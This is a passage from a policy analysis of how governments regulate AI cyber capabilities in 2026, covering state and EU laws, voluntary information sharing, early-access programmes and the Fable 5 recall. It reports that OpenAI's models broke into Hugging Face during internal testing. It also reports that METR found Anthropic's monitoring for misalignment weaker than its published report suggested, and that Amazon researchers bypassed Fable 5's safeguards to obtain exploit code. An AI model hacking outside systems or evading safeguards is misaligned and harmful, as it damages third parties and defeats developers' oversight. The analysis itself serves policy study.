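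All three state laws treat cyber risk in nearly the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their shared definition of catastrophic risk. The definition has the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act's and also covers unsupervised cyberattacks. The laws therefore have the same difficulty as the bill in dealing with a long series of smaller attacks.

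Only California's law is old enough to have results, and the Hugging Face breach was its first serious test. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the breach is not known to have hurt anyone. The law probably did not require a report unless OpenAI's models had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena argue that the case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. The emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, so the public does not yet know whether developers have reported any.

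### Whether the faster routes gave weaker duties

The table compares the five timelines. The last column estimates how much the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grew between the proposal and the first binding duty. The EU and Chinese figures use the doubling time of 9.8 months measured since 2019, and the others use the current one of four to six months. The Illinois timeline starts at the Senate vote, so it looks shorter than it was.

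| Rule | First proposal | Duties in force | Months | Deadline for reporting incidents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025; enforceable August 2026 | 51; 63 | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for cyber breaches under the code | 38-fold; 88-fold |
| China's Interim Measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | None fixed | 1.3-fold |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 4- to 8-fold |
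| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 72 hours | 13- to 45-fold |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 (Senate vote) | January 2027 | 7 | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 2- to 4-fold |

The EU was slow but appears to have produced the strongest law. It can test a model itself and order its withdrawal, which none of the three states can do. Its fines are also far larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. China's rule, which took four months, has the vaguest reporting duty and the least to do with hacking.

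The other cases don't fit this pattern. Illinois moved fast and still added an audit that California lacks, because its legislators copied most of the text from two existing laws and had to argue only about the additions. New York's law got weaker the longer it took, because the extra months gave the governor and the companies more time to bargain. In the EU, slow negotiations over the Act produced the powers and the fines, but the provisions on automated exploits came from a voluntary code that experts wrote in nine months.

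Taking longer did not make the rules more precise. The American states set exact deadlines in hours and days within about a year or two, while the EU's statute still has "without undue delay" after five years. The EU took so long because 27 governments and a parliament had to agree on who would have power over which companies. A regulator that already has the power, as the CAC did in 2023 and the AI Office does now, can act within weeks or months.

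Taking more time would not necessarily have produced laws that covered the summer's break-ins. The EU's negotiators agreed on their exemption for research in 2023, when few people expected a model to attack outsiders during a test. California's legislators wrote their law two years later and in much less time, yet they addressed models that a company uses only internally. The law requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. However, its threshold for reporting incidents is too high to include the Hugging Face breach.

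## Voluntary information sharing while rules are written

In voluntary information sharing, AI developers tell officials, defenders or each other about capabilities, flaws and incidents without a legal duty to do so. A government can ask developers what their models can do even if it has no suitable reporting law. Supporters see this sharing as a way to use the years agencies and legislatures spend writing rules. The US government and AI companies set up several channels for it in 2025 and 2026.

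### The case for learning first

In May 2026 Uren argued that Washington should spend some time watching and learning before it imposed strict rules on AI models. The argument depends on four claims:

1. Officials do not yet know what a good rule would require.
2. AI developers and software makers hold most of the facts that officials lack.
3. Companies can start sharing those facts at once.
4. What officials learn will make the eventual rule better.

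The export control on intrusion software supports the claim about ignorance, since its drafters did not realise that it covered ordinary defensive tools.

Companies hold only some of the relevant facts, and others are already public. Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that models like Mythos Preview should not have surprised anyone. In 2024 an AI agent built for a Pentagon research contest had found and patched a flaw in a widely used database program, and in 2025 a Google agent found about 20 zero-days. Both results were public. Researchers had also forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. Meserole overstates his case a little, because AISI found that Mythos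 Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend on hacking tasks. Officials still missed public warnings, and more reports won't help an office that lacks the staff to read them.

Recent examples support the claim that voluntary information sharing can be set up faster than rules can be written. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. CISA has been working on its rule for reporting cyber incidents since 2022.

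The last claim is the hardest to satisfy because the information must get to the people who will write the rule, and most existing channels don't reach them.

### What officials would need to know

Uren listed questions a government should be able to answer before it regulates. In the table, they are rewritten as reports that somebody could file. The severity scores in the second row come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

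| Uren's question | What to report | Who holds the facts | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many zero-days does each new model find? | Confirmed flaws, with the number of programs searched and the cost | Developers and companies with early access | At release, then quarterly |
| How severe are they? | CVSS scores | Software makers and the bodies that coordinate disclosure | Monthly |
| Is the trend up or down? | Results when successive models search the same programs on the same budget | AISI and CAISI | At each major release |
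| Are software makers fixing the flaws? | Share patched after 30 and 90 days | Software makers and coordinators | Monthly |
| What can older and open-weight models find? | Results of the same searches with those models | AISI, CAISI and independent researchers | Quarterly |
| Are the leading developers acting responsibly? | Break-ins, failed safeguards and the test results behind each release | Developers and their auditors | Within days of an incident; otherwise at release |

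Uren did not propose a timetable, but the pace of model development suggests that developers should report more than once a year. At current rates, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by 40% to 70% in three months. An annual report would mostly describe models that their developers had already replaced.

A count of the flaws a model finds means little without the number of programs searched and the cost. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* mentions that Mythos reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. If the next model finds 5,000, it may be less capable, its users may have searched less, or Mythos may have already found the easy flaws. An official setting a threshold needs to know which of these explains the drop.

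American developers can't answer the question about open-weight models, since the strongest come from Chinese companies. Government testers can answer it without the companies' help, because anyone can download the models. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 this way in July.

### From a finding to a published fix

Security researchers already have a routine for sharing dangerous information, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has written a patch. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed extending this routine to dangerous abilities in AI models. They interviewed 66 experts and designed a scheme with three roles. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, reports the ability to a coordinator, preferably a government office.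 The coordinator judges how serious it is and alerts defenders, such as government agencies, other AI developers and companies that rent out computing power.

The paper's worked example is close to what happened in 2026. In it, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws to patch. A year later, a hostile country builds an equally capable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

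The good outcome depends on having that year, but open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and many organisations take weeks or months to install a single patch.

Gold Eagle handles software flaws, not the abilities of AI models. The order that created it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to work with the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA and willing companies to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and prioritize patches.

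Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to find a flaw in a free software library that thousands of companies use. The team would normally write to the library's maintainers. If they don't answer, or if the flaw matters to the whole country, the team can report it through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts for CISA. The team may stay anonymous, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

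Gold Eagle's software checks whether a reported flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it. A report that meets the programme's requirements opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Coordinators then contact the maintainers and any other affected companies, and the maintainers write a patch. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the software maker and the finder publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions as soon as they hear of the flaw.

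Nobody in this chain can make the next person act. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws. If the library's maintainer is a volunteer on holiday, the flaw stays unfixed until they return.

### Whether Gold Eagle can cope

A month after Gold Eagle's launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported security experts' doubts about it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle used existing government authorities and resources, which does not suggest a large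 new staff.

If an analyst needs two hours for each report, the 10,000 flaws from Glasswing's month would take 20,000 hours, or about 125 people working full-time for a month. Automation would greatly reduce this work. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thinks users of Mythos and similar models have already become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. But somebody still has to find the right maintainer and persuade them to act.

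Gold Eagle may also collect too little data to answer Uren's questions. Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting to the software's maker first and to use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needs national coordination. Its data would then cover an unusual group of flaws. Officials could still learn something with little effort by asking everyone who reports a flaw which model found it and how much the search cost.

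The information the clearinghouse does collect will be valuable to thieves. Moussouris points out that an attacker who steals a store of unpatched flaws in nationally important software doesn't have to hack a thousand projects one by one. The risk grows as the clearinghouse succeeds in collecting more flaws.

Some experts would leave the work to industry. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was "no need for the government to step in here". IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had all started projects in the preceding months. But Stamos also wants the government to rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and frozen many of its partnerships under Trump. He has a good case on patching, because software makers know their own code and researchers already trust them. Industry is less able to tell which flaws foreign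 intelligence services want, or to warn a small water company that has never heard of the affected library. Lorenc, who runs one of the private projects, thinks such warnings are a very important job for government.

In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant reported that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Until a patch arrives, a warning with a workaround, such as switching off one feature, may be the only protection. Gold Eagle could justify its cost by sharing such warnings, even if regulators learned nothing from it.

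### What developers tell each other and the government

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main information-sharing channel between developers. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking. A member that discovers a new way to bypass models' safeguards can warn its competitors before criminals use it against their models.

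*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of related techniques, and safety procedures, but gave no counts or examples. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of implementation and use as unclear, and the update clarified only some of them.

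Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a member may use the information it receives, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. The list does not include advising a regulator. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how it might share information with governments. The narrow terms probably make companies more willing to share, but so far the information has gone to developers and not officials. The arrangement also left out xAI and the Chinese developers, though the Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

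CAISI is a more promising source of information for a future rule because it hears directly from developers. Meserole told Congress that many developers already had voluntary channels with CAISI, and he cited a May 2026 deal under which the government reviews models for national security before release. But the FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role, so the new office that writes the rules would need another way to get CAISI's information.

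Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before building new ones, since people share more readily with those they already trust. The Forum runs one of those channels and would benefit if Congress followed this advice, but Moussouris made much the same point when arguing against putting the Treasury in charge of Gold Eagle. Researchers and software makers have worked with the Carnegie Mellon team for decades, and the Treasury has no such relationships.

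### The legal protection companies want

A company that volunteers information takes several risks. Customers might sue it over what it shared, a regulator might use its report as evidence against it, and a competitor might obtain the report through a public records request. If it talks to other companies in its industry, somebody may accuse them all of collusion.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that the Act limits companies' liability for sharing information about cyber threats and defences, and gives them some protection from antitrust law, public disclosure and regulatory enforcement. Wiley advises companies considering Gold Eagle to check first whether the Act covers what they plan to do.

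Congress has made the protection unreliable. The Act was due to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and its latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate's version has been stalled since July, when a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget, both unrelated to information sharing.

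The Act also has an opponent in Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Thirty-five business associations want the ten-year extension. In early December, a company deciding whether to join Gold Eagle could not know if the Act would still protect it at Christmas.

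The June order is no substitute for the Act. It promises confidentiality to developers who show the government their models, but it also states that it creates no enforceable rights against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not rely on it to sue. A contract with the agency would be safer, and Wiley suggests that contractual terms might fill some of the gaps if the Act lapses.

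Even a renewed Act would be poorly suited to some AI information. Congress wrote it for information such as a newly found flaw or the address of a hostile server. A developer's finding that its unreleased model can plan a whole intrusion is harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues found more unusual problems, such as that a tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information may commit a crime by receiving it. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what developers may tell each other under antitrust and export law, and on when the government might have to make their reports public.

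Antitrust law became a practical concern for AI developers in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claim that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement between competitors. Telling a rival about a flaw in its safeguards is very different from agreeing with that rival to delay model releases. But the same people may discuss both in one meeting, and a cautious lawyer might tell them to avoid both topics. Guidance that lists the topics companies can safely discuss would help more than a general assurance that the government supports cooperation.

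### What companies disclosed in 2026

Companies may disclose an incident without a clear duty to do so, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face. European officials say OpenAI told them before it published the news on 21 July 2026. California's law probably did not require a report, so the American public learned of the breach mainly because OpenAI chose to publish.

That disclosure showed lawmakers that several texts had the same gap. Their rules were written for products on the market and deal poorly with accidents during internal tests. Anyone drafting a rule in 2027 knows to cover those tests. This is the best evidence that sharing improves later law, although it came from a public admission after an accident and not from any of the new channels.

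Europe's experience offers less support for voluntary sharing. The EU's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. It could then send formal requests because its powers had just taken effect, whereas an American agency under a voluntary scheme could only have asked again.

Companies handled weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, in a more orderly way. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. They said these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. In the same week, US officials urged organisations to move faster to encryption that resists new attacks, according to The Record's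 *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Officials heard first, defenders got a general warning, and attackers got no details, much as O'Brien and colleagues had proposed two years earlier.

The NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised. The companies announced no pause. The request may have been sensible, but other developers will notice that a voluntary report can lead to pressure to stop the work. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has both offensive and defensive reasons for wanting such findings kept quiet. Outsiders cannot check whether the secrecy serves defenders until the details come out.

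### Companies choose what to tell

A company can be open about most things and still omit important information. In October 2026 the research non-profit METR published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

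METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The subject was misalignment, not hacking ability, but monitoring should also catch a model breaking into somebody else's network. An official who relied on the published report would have overrated Anthropic's monitoring.

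Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critical outsider see the withheld material and publish an unflattering conclusion. The case supports voluntary schemes in which an independent reviewer sees what the company keeps from the public, but it is much weaker support for summaries that companies write themselves. Because the review is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can decline it.

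### Sharing gets harder as it becomes useful

Another problem with voluntary sharing, which the Frontier Model Forum itself describes, is that its value erodes quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Once officials use the information to draft a costly rule, companies will probably disclose less in their next reports.

This conflict has already arisen with Gold Eagle. The Treasury had promised banks that the results of scans of their systems would stay private and away from regulators, but Gold Eagle exists to share findings across government. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, says the biggest danger for a bank is sharing sensitive flaws without knowing who will see the information and how they might use it. Banks may share plenty if the Treasury keeps its promise,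 but bank regulators will learn nothing. Breaking the promise would give regulators a great deal of information only once, because banks would then stop sharing.

A government can reduce the conflict by giving the reports to a body that does not regulate. That body would remove the names and pass on totals, such as the share of serious flaws still unpatched after 90 days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main design decisions. Officials could answer most of Uren's questions from the totals, but could not tell whether a particular developer is acting responsibly. Removing the names also might not do much to hide developers' identities, because there are only a handful of leading developers.

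The Frontier Model Forum proposes solving this by keeping two systems separate. Companies would have a legal duty to report serious incidents that meet a precise definition, and would share near misses and early warnings voluntarily. The Forum warns that if joining a sharing forum can trigger a reporting duty, companies will limit what they say there. This division is reasonable, but it requires a reporting law, so voluntary sharing would complement regulation rather than replace it. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues similarly wanted Congress to create a stronger mandatory system for reporting dangerous capabilities, and listed a fully voluntary scheme only as an option if Congress did not.

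### The White House accord

The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 is the most prominent voluntary commitment so far. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of protection. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor also assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the arrangement and receives the reports.

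These are sensible steps for a company to take, and the promise to prevent hacking directly addresses the summer's break-ins. But a regulator would learn very little from them, because the reports go to the company's own board and none of the four layers gives the government test results, counts of flaws or accounts of incidents. The accord addresses only one of Uren's questions, whether the developers are acting responsibly, and the answer stays within each company. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the responsible official could read the outside verifier's full report on a very large developer.

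The accord would be much more useful with a short addition in which the signatories agree to send CAISI each auditor's findings and the figures in the table above. They could agree on common definitions at the regular meetings they have already promised to hold to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings themselves may raise antitrust concerns, which is another reason for the government to say clearly what competitors may discuss.

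Critics of voluntary schemes worry most that they delay law. The accord gives some support to this concern, because it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". The June order likewise authorises no mandatory licensing. The record is mixed, though, since members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the order, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement during those weeks. Voluntary promises did not prevent either measure, but they do give reluctant legislators an easy reason to wait.

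Legislators can limit the delay by starting work on the law now and setting a date for using the information companies have shared. One such date is around 1 February 2027, soon after the new Congress begins. That is when a report on AI's risks and opportunities is due from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump announced on 4 October with 120 days to report. If the officials can't say how many serious flaws the latest models have found and how many remain unpatched, Congress will have good reason to require companies to report those figures.

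## Early access before release, and proposals to slow development

Officials can learn from reports what a model can do, but reports don't delay public access to it. A developer can delay access by holding back a finished model while defenders work with it, or by slowing the research that produces the next model. A government can ask or order a developer to do either.

Giving defenders early access delays public release without changing how fast capabilities grow, whereas slowing development reduces that growth. Suppose the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every four to six months. If every developer releases its models one month late, the tasks that public models can complete at any given time are 11% to 16% shorter than they would have been. But they still lengthen as fast as before, so an agency that needs two years to write a rule faces the same 16- to 64-fold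 growth. Halving the speed of development would double the doubling time and reduce growth over those two years to between 4- and 8-fold. A short delay can still help defenders a lot, because they can use it to repair software with a model that attackers don't have.

### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and in June it extended the programme to about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that the first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

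OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 to its customers on 23 April, with safeguards against dangerous requests. On 7 May it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved security partners, under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) gives both dates). The programme therefore gave vetted defenders a better tool two weeks after ordinary users got GPT-5.5, but no early access to GPT-5.5 itself.

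Glasswing's head start was also shorter than the nine weeks Anthropic waited before releasing a comparable model to the public. GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, came out after 16 days, and from then on only OpenAI's safeguards kept much of the same hacking ability from the public. A company that holds back a model on its own therefore gains time only until a competitor releases a similar one.

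Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, fixed 271 Firefox bugs, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World (2026). Cloudflare, another partner, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. InfoQ (2026) reports that the scan found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical.

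Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 (6%), according to a company dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes. Maintainers had patched a larger share of the high or critical flaws reported to them, 75 of 530 (14%), according to a news report on longform.social. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

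These percentages may be unfair to the maintainers, since some of the reports were probably only days old. But they leave out the thousands of issues Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. On 9 June, 18 days after those figures, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were probably still open, so the company was relying on Fable 5's safeguards to keep customers from exploiting them.

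### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A week before that release, President Trump signed an order that gives the government early access to such models. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the process. They had to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify.

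The rest depends on the developer's cooperation. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will use the model early. Because the test is secret, a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will qualify.

The order's 30-day review is voluntary, although Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) says it is required. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, not when it releases the model to the public. The order does not specify how long the partners should have access before the public release.

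A May draft of the executive order had allowed up to 90 days of early access. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it, then cancelled the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would make the United States lose its lead over China. The June version cut the period to 30 days.

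Both versions state that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. This only stops officials from citing the order as authority to block a release. The order leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It had to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off all users from both models.

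The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who criticised Gold Eagle, told Axios that defenders need all AI models to help them in this way.

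The government objected partly to what a person familiar with its thinking called a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic had handled the release, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it. By then, some had switched to cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

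Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since started to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work. A government that had accepted such a scale beforehand would have found it easier to justify a recall over a dangerous bypass and harder to justify one otherwise.

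On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios reported the next day that OpenAI had started with around 20 companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that CAISI ran more tests, the Commerce Department approved a wider launch, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. The delay was 13 days, about what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected.

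Neither intervention went through the order's process, which was not due until 1 August. On 4 August, the White House reviewed the finished framework with the companies but did not publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### What fits into 30 days

Testing a model is fairly quick, but fixing the flaws it finds involves many more people. The table shows the estimated time from testing to repair for a typical serious flaw, assuming testers report each flaw to the software maker as soon as they have checked it.

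| Step | Days needed | Basis | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | 6 | AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | 6 |
| Check the flaws and report them | 7 | Assumption | 13 |
| Write a patch | 45 | Assumption, from half of the usual 90-day disclosure period | 58 |
| Install the patch | 43 | Verizon's median for flaws that attackers already exploit | 101 |

By this estimate, 30 days is enough to test a model and report the worst vulnerabilities it finds, with 17 days left to work on patches. Half of all patch installations would still be unfinished after 101 days. The 90 days in the May draft would have been enough to write most patches and spend about a month installing them, so the cut to 30 days mostly removed time for repairs.

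The best-prepared organisations can go much faster. Mozilla put its fixes into a Firefox release within the first month of Glasswing. If a software maker writes a patch in a week and a federal agency meets CISA's three-day limit, the sequence takes 23 days. Open-source projects whose maintainers already want fewer reports are the slowest. At the rate of 97 patches in 45 days, they would need about two years to fix the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May.

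Amy Robertson, chief engineer for cyber intelligence at the defence contractor MITRE, made a similar objection the day after Trump signed the order. She told a panel that 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems, but not for defenders to build a response. They have to validate findings, decide what to fix first and coordinate patches between suppliers. She is right that 30 days alone is too short, but the trusted partners' period comes afterwards. If the government had tested Mythos Preview for 30 days before Glasswing began, and Glasswing had then run for its actual 63 days, defenders would have had 93 days before Fable 5 came out.

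That total is close to the software industry's convention. According to Anthropic's first report on Glasswing, finders normally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. But software makers can use the first 30 days only if the government tells them about the flaws it finds, and the NSA may want to keep some for its own use.

Early access would also be more useful if it reached the right people. Vaibhav Garg, who runs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, told the same panel that private companies should not decide alone who gets access, because they might leave out organisations essential to protecting infrastructure. But many of those organisations can't run a frontier model, check its findings and patch their systems at scale. A small rural telephone company, for example, would gain more from a tested patch than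 from access to the model.

### From voluntary review to a mandatory one

Critics of the June order disagree about whether it is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said a voluntary order does almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary status a "fiction" and warned that officials could use such orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, worried that a future administration could turn the arrangement into an approval system.

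The events of June support much of this worry. After the Fable 5 directive, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not dare to defy the White House. An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. Two weeks later, OpenAI received only a request, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

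Both companies objected to case-by-case review. OpenAI said such review should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders too. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. A mandatory system could therefore leave developers freer than a voluntary one, if the statute limits what officials may demand and how long they may take.

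On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government did not finish in time.

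This last provision protects developers from open-ended reviews like the improvised ones in June. It could also allow a dangerous model to be released because the NSA is short of staff. A developer might answer questions slowly to use up the time, so the regulations under the bill should pause the deadline while the NSA waits for answers. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would be a sensible backstop for a model that looks dangerous on day 60.

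The NSA could quickly run short of staff to review models before release. R&D World reports that, by one tracker's count, the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026. If five developers each submitted a model every 49 days, the NSA would have about three models under review at once if each review took 30 days, and about six if each took 60. With 60-day reviews, a developer would often finish its next model before the NSA had cleared the last one.

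The bill's requirements would not start quickly either, because the Commerce Department would first have to write regulations for covered models. A first rule on frontier models would probably take two to four years unless officials hurry. Like the other AI bills, this one will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares proposals by the heads of three leading developers for permanent bodies to conduct such reviews. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that industry pays for and the government oversees, with voluntary reviews at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. Any of these plans would be harder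 for startups and open-source developers to satisfy than for the three large companies, and critics fear that the rules would entrench those companies.

### The case for slowing development

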